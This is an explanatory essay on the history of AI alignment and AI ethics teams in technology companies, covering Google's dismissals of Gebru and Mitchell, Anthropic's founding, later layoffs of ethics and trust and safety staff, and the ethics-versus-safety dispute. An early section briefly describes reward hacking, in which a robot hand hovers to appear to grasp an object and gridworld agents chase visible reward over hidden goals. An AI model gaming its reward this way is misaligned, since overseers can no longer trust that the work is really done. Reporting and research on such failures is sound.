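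*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists other topics that overlap with accidents, including privacy, fairness, security and abuse. It strongly supports work on all of these but leaves that work to others. A footnote separates security, where an adversary attacks a legitimate AI system, from abuse, where an adversary uses an AI system to attack someone else. Companies later divided the work similarly, giving accidents to alignment teams and fairness to responsible AI teams. The paper probably recorded this division more than it caused it, since fairness researchers already had their own workshop. The boundary also shifted over time. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues widened "safety" to include monitoring and effects on larger systems.

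### The first alignment teams

OpenAI's founders started it as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015 and cited the risks of advanced AI as one of their reasons. Dario Amodei joined from Google in 2016 to work on safety and later ran all of OpenAI's research. At DeepMind, a safety team formed around Shane Legg, the chief scientist.

Safety researchers at the two competing laboratories worked together. In 2017 Paul Christiano, who had also co-written *Concrete Problems*, and colleagues at both laboratories published a way of training a system without writing down its objective. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one. A second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. The method later became a standard part of training chatbots. It also produced a clear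 case of reward hacking, in which a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

DeepMind's researchers turned several of the 2016 problems into tests. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents tiny simulated worlds in which an agent moves around a grid. The agent receives a visible reward in each world, and in some the researchers also keep a hidden score of whether it behaved as they wanted. Two standard learning algorithms became good at collecting the visible reward but failed the tests where the two measures differed. The researchers had expected this, because neither algorithm had a way to detect the difference.

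Researchers could run these experiments without customers or the agreement of anyone outside the laboratory. Mitchell's team studied products already in use, so acting on almost every finding required a product manager to change something.

### Different founders, funders and managers

The founders of the alignment groups mostly came from machine learning, and some had ties to the small network of nonprofits concerned with the long-term future. A grant from one of those nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute, supported Christiano's work on the 2016 paper. The paper's acknowledgements also include thanks to Holden Karnofsky, who ran the funder Open Philanthropy. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

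The ethics groups drew on machine learning too, but also on law and social science. Their companies funded them and employed many of the field's leading researchers. Google and Microsoft were the fairness workshop's only corporate sponsors in 2016. By 2019, the workshop had grown into a full conference, and DeepMind, Spotify and Twitter were sponsors as well.

Reporting lines probably mattered more than money. Legg had co-founded DeepMind, and Amodei became OpenAI's vice president of research, so alignment researchers at both places worked under someone who shared their concerns and could assign staff and computers. Gebru and Mitchell reported to Samy Bengio, a Google Brain researcher they regarded as an ally. But the executives above him were mainly responsible for all of the company's research, including research used in its largest products.

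Before 2020, alignment researchers seldom had to ask anyone to delay a launch, because OpenAI had hardly anything to sell and their work concerned systems that did not yet exist. No one had seriously tested their authority over a commercial product, so it would be wrong to conclude that laboratories simply valued alignment more than ethics.

### Authority, incentives and personal risk

Three groups of researchers interviewed people who did ethics work in technology companies. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and observed work in the field. They called these people "ethics owners", from the business habit of saying that someone owns a project. Moss and Metcalf developed the work in a longer report, *Ethics Owners* (2020).

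Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). They excluded people who only did research because they wanted people whose work affected products. Ali and colleagues held their 25 interviews later and added about 40 hours of observation at talks and industry events in 2022. Their interviewees included four machine learning staff from outside ethics, so that they could learn how colleagues saw ethics workers.

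The first problem was that many of these people had no proper position. Of the 26 whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 14 worked alone and 11 volunteered on top of their official jobs. Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model about to launch. The companies in Metcalf and colleagues' study had given people the job but not settled where it belonged. Interviewees disagreed about whether to answer to an inward-facing executive, such as the chief technical officer, or an outward-facing one, such as the chief lawyer. Legal, policy, content moderation and product design staff all had some claim to the subject.

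Even an official team depended on other people's budgets. Ali and colleagues found that product managers controlled the time and money for testing fairness or replacing a faulty dataset. One former engineer said sometimes no vice president would back her team if it got in the way of a launch. When Rakova and colleagues presented early findings at a workshop, participants recommended giving people at several levels of a company the power to veto a system.

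Incentives worked against the staff as well. Companies judged employees by revenue, users and launches. Volunteers told Rakova and colleagues that they struggled to fit their ethics work into performance reviews. An interviewee told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. This argument works best after a scandal. Staff interviewed in 2019 used to ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

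The standard of proof was also uneven. An intern at a company that made its money from users' attention told Ali and colleagues his team had to show that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it. He never saw evidence that strong. Moss and Metcalf add that ethics owners have data about users but little about people who don't use the product and may still be harmed by it. Companies also rarely mention products they decided not to launch, so staff elsewhere learn more from public failures than from these quiet successes. According to Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), some ethics owners had begun to swap cases semi-secretly at informal gatherings.

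AI ethics staff had little formal authority, so those who objected took on the risk themselves. One man told Ali and colleagues that he had left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected that he would be the first to see any serious fault near a launch and would then have to become a whistleblower with no protection. Interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who often felt obliged to speak up. Several cited Gebru's departure from Google. Rakova and colleagues noted signs of stress in their interviews, and some of their interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020.

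All three samples are small, and the researchers found many of their interviewees through personal contacts, so the percentages are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. But Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so some of the worst stories may be missing. The studies agree closely on authority and incentives, even though they cover different companies and years. None of them included alignment researchers, so they can't show whether ethics staff had a harder time than their alignment colleagues.

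### The exits of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

In September 2020 about 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Google was already using one in its search engine. Two of the company's responsible AI teams attended the meeting, but nobody had invited Gebru's team. That month Gebru began a paper on the risks of such models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Mitchell and other members of the Ethical AI team joined them. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* reviewed earlier research on the models' energy use and on biases in training data too large for anyone to check.

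In late November Megan Kacholia, an executive above Gebru's manager, Bengio, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Kacholia gave Bengio a document listing the paper's faults, which he could read aloud to Gebru but not send. Gebru replied that she would remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and set up a clearer process. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team was stable. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women in Google Brain, accusing the company of silencing marginalised people and urging colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nothing came of them.

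Gebru had offered to leave at a later date under certain conditions. Kacholia turned down the conditions and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing her message to the mailing list as conduct unfit for a Google manager. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints Gebru's message and the account that Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, sent to staff. Dean wrote that reviewers needed two weeks but got one day, and that the paper went to the conference before they had responded. He also said the paper ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had warned the public relations and policy staff before she began, and that more than 30 researchers had received a draft.

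Both accounts of the process may be accurate, since telling people about a paper is different from submitting it for formal review. Dean's objection to the content is harder to accept as a reason for withdrawing the whole paper, because authors can add missing citations and the conference's reviewers accepted the work. Simonite could not establish who decided to stop the paper. Some employees blamed its closeness to Google's search and advertising business. Others suspected that responsible AI teams with better connections to the product groups thought Gebru was intruding on their area of work. One Google researcher described her as unusually confrontational, and Google said managers had withheld details because they feared she would spread them around the company.

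Columbia Journalism Review reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised to look into what had happened and wrote that the company had to accept responsibility for losing a prominent Black woman. Gebru replied that he had not apologised for what the company did to her.

Mitchell then wrote a program to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. In January 2021 Google locked her out of its systems, and fired her on 19 February. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said that firing Gebru had traumatised the team and that Google was punishing them for it, as Bloomberg News reported in *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga*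 (2021). Her lawyers said the dismissal followed her complaints about race and gender equity.

Margaret Mitchell's program for collecting the notes is consistent with Google's security complaint, though Google could have had a valid rule and still enforced it selectively. The team lost both its leaders in less than three months, and Bengio soon left for Apple.

### Marian Croak's centre

The day before it fired Mitchell, Google announced that Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, would lead a new centre for responsible AI research and engineering. Grant and Bass (2021) wrote in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* that she would report to Dean and take over the Ethical AI team and several groups working on fairness. Kacholia no longer oversaw these researchers. Croak, who is Black, said that people in the field disagreed about whose definition of fairness or safety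 to use and that she wanted a more diplomatic conversation. Gebru told reporters that she was most disappointed with Croak for "legitimizing this" (Taipei Times, 2021).

Google had moved the remaining team into a larger central one. The new leader was more senior than Gebru or Mitchell had been and reported more directly to Dean, the head of research. But Dean had publicly defended the decision about the paper.

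In May 2021 Croak said that her team would double to 200 researchers over the coming years and that Pichai had agreed to raise its operating budget, as Mickle (2021) reported in *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*. Google gave Tech Brew no dates or amounts when asked, according to *What on earth are they doing?* (2021). Doubling to 200 implies that the team had about 100 people, although Google also claimed to have hundreds working on responsible AI. The larger number presumably included product, legal and policy staff outside Croak's centre.

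A year after promising to double its AI ethics team, Google still would not give a headcount. In Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), Alex Hanna, a former member of the Ethical AI team, said the doubling "definitely hasn’t happened". She had left that February, nine months into a plan meant to take several years, so her account shows at most that progress was slow. Tulsee Doshi, the centre's head of product, said that uniting five or six teams had given them shared goals and more attention from senior management, and had made it easier to turn Model Cards into a tool for the whole company.

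The merger did not require product groups to get the centre's approval before a release. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the centre, said that Search, Ads and YouTube had no obligation to seek an ethics review, and that his colleagues had to convince product groups that ethics would improve the product. Although Google had just put him on paid leave, Lemoine thought the company was heading in the right direction, and he named YouTube and Safe Search as groups that did ask for reviews. Hanna found that the approval of research papers was as arbitrary as before and depended heavily on who reviewed them.

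### The departure from OpenAI

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, took $1 billion from Microsoft, and began selling access to GPT-3, its largest language model, in June 2020. The people at OpenAI who worried about powerful models were also building them. Amodei, one of its best-known safety researchers, had helped lead the work on GPT-3.

In late December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei and a handful of colleagues were leaving to start a new project. According to OpenAI, they had said the project would probably focus less on products and more on research. The group included his sister Daniela Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, and Chris Olah, who had co-written *Concrete Problems* with him. They founded Anthropic in 2021 and announced that May that the company would make large AI systems more reliable and easier to understand and steer.

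Amodei later gave fuller reasons for leaving OpenAI. In a 2023 interview with Fortune, he said that after building early language models, a group inside the company had come to believe that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that greater size alone would not give them good values. The group's members trusted one another and wanted to act on both beliefs together. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was wrong to say the group had left because of the Microsoft deal or because they opposed selling products. He said he had found it unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision of how to run a laboratory and preferred to try his own.

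These explanations came from a founder with a company to promote, and the later ones came after Anthropic had its own products. They fit the original announcement reasonably well, though the announcement put more weight on avoiding product work. Nobody involved described a single dispute comparable to the one over Gebru's paper. OpenAI kept some of its alignment work, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher from DeepMind, joined in January 2021 to lead it. Christiano left the same month to start a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center.

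Gebru also founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Hanna joined. It opened in December 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations. Anthropic had raised $124 million from investors that May, in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on the risks of AI. Much of the difference came from their plans. Gebru's institute could study other companies' systems from outside, but Anthropic's founders wanted to run safety experiments on large models they had trained themselves. Having their own company meant they no longer had to persuade another company's executives to listen, but they had to raise the money for the next model themselves.

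## Layoffs of ethics and trust and safety staff since 2022

Less than a year after Gebru opened her institute, several of the largest employers of ethics and trust and safety staff began laying them off. The whole technology industry was shrinking, and *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) put its layoffs since 2022 at more than 300,000.

News reports usually described these teams as axed or disbanded, which was often accurate, but many team members stayed at the company in other jobs. The table lists what happened to the staff separately from what happened to their work. The Twitch totals are estimates based on former employees' reports that the company laid off about 50 people, 15% of the department.

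| When | Team | Headcount | The staff | The work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Meta, Responsible Innovation | About 24 → 0 | Most moved to product teams | Continued inside product teams, according to Meta |
| November 2022 | Twitter, machine learning ethics | Unknown → 1 | Nearly all lost their jobs | Largely ended |
| October 2022 to May 2023 | Twitter, all trust and safety, including contractors | 4,062 → 2,849 | Left the company | Continued, with far fewer engineers |
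| 2020 to March 2023 | Microsoft, Ethics and Society | About 30 → about 7 → 0 | Most moved in October 2022; the rest lost their jobs | Passed to product teams; a separate office still wrote the rules |
| Spring 2023 | Twitch, trust and safety | About 330 → 280 | About 50 lost their jobs | Continued, with more outsourcing |
| Spring 2023 | Twitch, AI ethics | Unknown → 0 | Lost their jobs | Ended as a separate activity |
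| 2020 to November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Nearly 40 → about 25 → 0 | Some lost their jobs; most of the rest joined the generative AI team | Continued in part, according to Meta |
| 2026 | Meta, content moderation | Some teams down by half or two-thirds | Many lost their jobs | AI systems took over a growing share |

### Twitter and X

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, and about a week later the company laid off nearly all of its machine learning ethics team. Raw Story's *Fact checking on social media is becoming a thing of the past*, citing CNBC figures, reports that one member remained. The team studied whether Twitter's algorithms treated some users unfairly. Its leader, Rumman Chowdhury, had launched a contest that rewarded outsiders for finding bias in one of the algorithms, and Gizmodo called the contest the first of its kind. Staff expected the cut, and Bove, citing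 Wired, reports that they hurried to publish months of research before Musk took over.

Twitter told employees by email that the layoffs were "an effort to place Twitter on a healthy path", Platformer's *Twitter, cut in half* reported. Musk said the company was losing more than $4 million a day.

Twitter laid off about half of its workforce in that round but, according to CNBC, only 15% of its trust and safety department. More trust and safety cuts followed, including a round that *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (Wagner, 2023) reported in January 2023.

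The most precise figures come from Twitter, which Musk renamed X in July 2023. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, legally required X to disclose its staffing and published the answers in January 2024. Between October 2022 and May 2023, X's trust and safety workforce fell by 30%, from 4,062 to 2,849. The number of trust and safety engineers, who built tools for finding abuse, fell by 80%, from 279 to 55. The Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety* also reports the 80% drop. X kept most of its moderators, who judged individual posts. The number on its own payroll fell from 107 to 51, but the number of contract moderators fell only from 2,613 to 2,305.

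X also told the regulator that it had become 20% slower to respond to reports of hateful posts and 75% slower to respond to reports of hateful direct messages. The company had changed its rules and restored many banned accounts in the same months, so the staff cuts may not explain the whole slowdown. But few other companies have disclosed both their staffing and a measure of how well their staff did the work.

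X had cut more than 1,000 trust and safety jobs by May 2023. In January 2024, it said it would hire 100 moderators for a new centre in Austin, Texas, to work mainly on child sexual exploitation.

### Meta's Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI teams

Margaret Stewart, a vice president at Facebook, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to find possible harms in products and updates. Its roughly two dozen engineers and ethics specialists consulted users, academics and privacy experts. The company, by then called Meta, disbanded the team in September 2022, soon after reporting its first fall in revenue since going public. Meta said it remained committed to the team's aims and would reassign most of its members, but it did not guarantee everyone a job (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). In March 2023, Meta told Bove that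 most of the team's former members were still at the company and worked directly with product teams.

Meta's separate Responsible AI team lasted longer. In June 2022, Meta announced a decentralised structure for its AI organisation (Meta, 2022), and the Responsible AI staff began to work more closely with product designers. Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, which summarises reporting by Insider, reports that the team had 30 people in 2020, later nearly 40, and about 25 by October 2023. During that time, the team merged with a social impact team and then lost staff. It also published more than 20 system cards, which explain how Facebook and Instagram choose what to recommend.

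By then the team focused on legal compliance. One Meta insider described its concern as "How ... we make sure we don't break any laws or get sued again." Jerome Pesenti, who had led Meta's AI group, called the change reasonable but acknowledged not everyone liked it.

In November 2023 Meta split up what was left of its Responsible AI team. Most of the staff joined the generative AI team and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta spokesman Jon Carvill said the staff would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company and that the change would help Meta meet its future needs, The Decoder reported.

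Meta dispersed both teams, in the sense used earlier for Facebook's security staff. Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, saw some logic in moving ethics staff closer to engineers, since each could learn the other's goals and constraints. But in TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*, he said a company also needs a separate layer of governance for legal and other risks. Meta isn't known to have published how much time the reassigned staff still spent on ethics, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work continued.

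### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. It invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harms their product might cause. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of the team to other parts of the company, leaving about seven people.

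Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a recording of the meeting that followed. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, said the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider because of the team's concern about harm to society. He declined, saying the pressures had not changed. He also said the team was evolving, not going away, and that product teams would do more of its work. Five months later, on 6 March 2023, he told the remaining staff on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

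Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the company's rules, stayed open. Microsoft said that hundreds of people across the company worked on these issues, some of them in new teams that had grown significantly (Duffy, 2023, *'It's an especially bad time'*). In May 2024 the company counted more than 400 people, up from about 350 a year earlier, with over half of them full-time. The increase supports Microsoft's claim that the work as a whole was growing, but the count combines people with very different duties.

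Former employees thought the Office of Responsible AI could not replace their team. One said that product staff would read the office's principles and not know how to apply them, so the team showed them how and wrote rules where none existed.

Even before it closed, the team had limited influence. In 2022 its researchers tested Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from written descriptions. When they entered an artist's name and a medium such as painting, the results were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The researchers suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for the artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before releasing the tool in a few countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch in response to the team's concerns, which may refer to other changes.

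### Twitch

In the spring of 2023, Amazon's live-streaming service Twitch laid off about 50 people who had dealt with abusive, illegal or harmful behaviour. It also closed a new AI ethics team, according to Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023). A former employee told Duffy that Twitch had recently hired more outside contractors to handle reports and seemed to think this made the cuts safe. The employee said contractors could process complaints but were less useful for deciding what the rules should be. Much of the abuse on Twitch happens live, so staff have little time to react.

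In May 2024 Twitch ended the contracts of all nine members of its Safety Advisory Council, a group of outside experts, streamers and volunteer moderators. CNBC's *Twitch terminates all members of its Safety Advisory Council* (2024) reported that each had earned $10,000 to $20,000 a year. Twitch replaced them mainly with Twitch Ambassadors, streamers it had chosen for their positive effect on its community. Twitch said the new members would bring fresh and diverse perspectives, but it wouldn't say whether it would pay them.

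### Meta loosens its rules and automates its reviews

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the White House, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and let users add notes to misleading posts instead. It would also rely on users to report less serious violations instead of scanning for them automatically. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, presented the changes as a return to free expression after too many mistaken removals. He said the trust and safety staff who wrote and enforced the rules would move from California to Texas. Meta also relaxed its rules on hateful speech about women, immigrants and transgender people.

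Meta also changed how it reviewed new features before launch. Its risk specialists had usually needed to approve them, but in May 2025 NPR obtained internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of these reviews, which covered users' privacy and harm to society. Product staff would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision, with a list of requirements to meet. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new or complicated problems. Whether a person reviewed a feature therefore depended largely on who classified it as low-risk. In October Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, telling staff that automation had reduced the need for them.

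### The profession at TrustCon 2025

Charlotte Willner, who built Facebook's first safety operations team, spoke in July 2025 at TrustCon, the annual conference of the trust and safety professional association, where she is executive director. She said people in the field used to believe that laws and institutions would hold even when individual companies made bad choices, but that those institutions had proved more fragile than expected.

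Most of the programme covered practical matters, such as apps that create fake nude images, age checks, the use of AI in moderation, and moderators' mental health. In Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025), the journalist Casey Newton complained that no leader in the field had resigned or spoken publicly against the retreat. Attendees explained to him that they feared for their jobs and, because of threats, for their safety, and some had never expected much of their employers. A few colleagues quietly obstructed efforts to sideline their teams, while others did the minimum, took medical leave or quit.

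Many trust and safety workers told Newton that their jobs had changed little, because new child safety laws kept them busy. But he feared that trust and safety would come to resemble human resources, a department that claims to serve people but mostly protects the company from lawsuits. His evidence comes from conference attendees who still had jobs in the field, so it probably understates the damage to those who had left.

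### xAI and the Grok images

Musk's AI company, xAI, took over X in March 2025. In late December 2025, users of X found that xAI's chatbot Grok would edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations in January 2026. xAI first restricted the feature on X to paying subscribers, then said it had blocked such edits to pictures of real people.

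CNN reported that xAI's safety team was already small compared with its competitors' and had lost several members in the weeks before the scandal, including the head of product safety. A person familiar with the company told CNN that Musk had long been unhappy with limits on what Grok could produce.

The departures came too close to the scandal for outsiders to separate their effects from those of Musk's own preferences. A larger team might have warned him more forcefully, or stopped the feature if it had the power to block releases. But if Musk wanted fewer restrictions, extra staff without that power would probably have made little difference.

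### AI replaces moderators, 2026

Many of the 2026 cuts affected content reviewers, and the companies cited AI as a reason. Meta announced in March that it would moderate its platforms with more advanced AI systems. In May it laid off about 8,000 people, around a tenth of its workforce. A source told NPR that another 7,000 would change roles (*Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI*, 2026). According to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), AI carried out half of Meta's content review by June, and the company expected that share to grow by the end of the year.

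Meta's leaders had decided to make deeper cuts and shrink teams across the company by 60%, but Zuckerberg changed his mind, according to a Reuters investigation summarised by Klaric (2026) in *The Pulse*. Some moderation teams still lost half or two-thirds of their staff, an employee told the Guardian in a report quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026).

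Employees said the new systems struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users now found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Those figures are averages, so the systems could still do worse than people in less common languages. A worker trying to correct a wrongly removed post also needs a colleague to call, and one employee had found that entire teams no longer existed.

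TikTok cut trust and safety jobs for a second year running, with layoffs reported in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). An employee told AsiaOne that the company had cut about 20 positions in Singapore (*TikTok lays off staff in Singapore amid global restructuring*, 2026). *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reported that layoffs at the two companies affected hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain, and that the companies moved some of the work elsewhere. By November, some of the moderators TikTok had fired were contesting its decision (Elton, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, 2026).

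### Why these teams were vulnerable

Cost-cutting explains when the first layoffs happened better than it explains which teams were cut. Meta's revenue had fallen, Twitter was losing money, and Microsoft was cutting 10,000 jobs when it closed Ethics and Society. But Microsoft had invested $11 billion in OpenAI, so it had little need to save the team's seven salaries. Twitch's nine advisers cost at most $180,000 a year in total. The leaked recording, in which Montgomery talked about speed, is better evidence of Microsoft's motives than a press statement. Jevin West, a professor at the University of Washington, similarly told Duffy that companies racing to release AI probably did not want teams slowing them down.

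Weak legal duties also made these teams easier to cut. Duffy noted that US politicians had often criticised technology companies but passed few new rules for them. When Zuckerberg announced more layoffs in 2023, he promised to keep meeting Meta's "critical and legal obligations". The work that lasted fits this explanation. Meta's Responsible AI team turned to compliance before it closed, and people at TrustCon were busy with age checks that new laws required.

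Stronger laws have not protected jobs. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks, but it sets no minimum number of moderators. Newton argues that the law helped turn an idealistic profession into box-checking. X cut its trust and safety staff by 45% in the Asia-Pacific region, more than its worldwide average, although Australia had an active regulator. A company can meet a legal duty with software or contractors if the regulator accepts the result.

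Political pressure explains the later changes better than the earlier ones. Republicans in Congress had spent years accusing platforms of censoring conservatives. Newton believes Meta loosened its speech rules in 2025 to win favour with Trump, and the timing supports this. But politics explains little about why Meta and Microsoft closed teams in 2022 and 2023, because those teams mostly examined product design and did not decide which political posts to remove.

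Some observers thought Musk's cuts at Twitter had made it easier for other companies to follow. Katie Paul, director of the research group Tech Transparency Project, told Duffy that Twitter had "provided cover for them". This may be true of the 2023 layoffs, but Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team before Musk bought Twitter. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy director, suggested that chief executives had also grown tired of paying for large safety teams while still facing constant criticism.

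Companies often said that other staff could do the same work, and do it better inside product teams. This explanation is most plausible at Microsoft, which had several groups working on responsible AI and kept a central office. Even there, writing the rules was a different job from helping designers follow them. The explanation is a poor one for Twitter's closure of its machine learning ethics team, because nobody is known to have taken over the team's research.

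### Whether alignment teams were spared

Alignment researchers mostly escaped the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, largely because most of the cuts came at social media and software companies that employed few of them. The best-known alignment teams were at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and the first two companies were raising money and hiring. In July 2023, four months after Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team, OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far.

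Alignment work had also become commercially useful. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a method that Christiano and his colleagues had developed for learning from human preferences. The method made the chatbot better at following instructions, which made it attractive to product managers, whereas ethics staff more often brought them reasons to delay or change a launch.

This does not prove that executives valued alignment more than ethics. A fair comparison would need companies that employed both kinds of team and had to cut jobs at the same time. A fast-growing company could also dissolve its alignment team, as OpenAI did in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

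## The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety researchers

In March 2023, while technology companies were laying off ethics staff, an old disagreement between AI ethics and AI safety researchers became a public quarrel. Ethics researchers study the harms that responsible AI teams work on, and safety researchers study misalignment and other catastrophic risks. Many people on both sides work at universities and nonprofits rather than companies.

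Some safety researchers had already conceded part of the ethics researchers' case. *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2022) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that some people working on policy for very advanced AI "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider" its immediate harms.

### The 2023 open letters

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 March 2023, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace them. It also mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, and recommended independent audits, liability for harm and watermarks on AI-generated material. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, who had recently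 cut Twitter's ethics staff.

The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper at the centre of Timnit Gebru's exit from Google. Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their two other listed co-authors replied on 31 March. They agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarking, but objected to the letter's "fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's institute, DAIR, they blamed present harms on the people and corporations that deploy automated systems and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people didn't have.

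A second, one-sentence statement in May said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It mentioned no present harms. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

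Others tried to combine the two causes. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that worrying about extinction was no reason to stop discussing present harms. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the advocacy group Encode Justice published a joint letter proposing US policies to address both risks.

### Whether distant risks distract from present harms

The ethics side's main charge is that attention, money and talent are limited, and that talk of extinction takes them away from people whom AI already harms. Critics add that companies benefit from such talk. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) explains that warning of extinction makes a company's technology sound powerful, which helps the company attract staff and investors. The company can also appear to welcome regulation while avoiding rules on copyright,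 surveillance or pay that would affect its current products.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divide the charge against talk of extinction into four claimed effects: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, corporate messages focused on the future, and laws aimed at future systems. They find little evidence that such talk causes any of them. ChatGPT's success, for example, is a simpler explanation for the rise in both investment and worry. On lawmaking, they note that California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, but readers can check these examples themselves.

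In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes the public less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI catastrophe, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants who read the catastrophe headlines rated AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which every group considered more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, participants who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms somewhat lower, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce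 this.

These experiments are good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about more than one kind of risk. However, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The charge is also more plausible inside a single company, where two teams may compete for engineers and computers within a fixed budget.

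Some policies also conflict directly. A commenter quoted in *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI* pointed out that many analysts worried about extinction had wanted only a few companies to build advanced AI, to reduce racing. Concentrating power in those companies could worsen present harms.

### Whether ethics research is hard to turn into engineering

Safety researchers counter that ethics researchers often recommend things engineers cannot build. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the scoping argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. A call for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right, but it does not specify what an engineer should change in a model or its training. The engineers ran into this problem when they asked ethics staff what fairness score counted as a pass and often got no answer.

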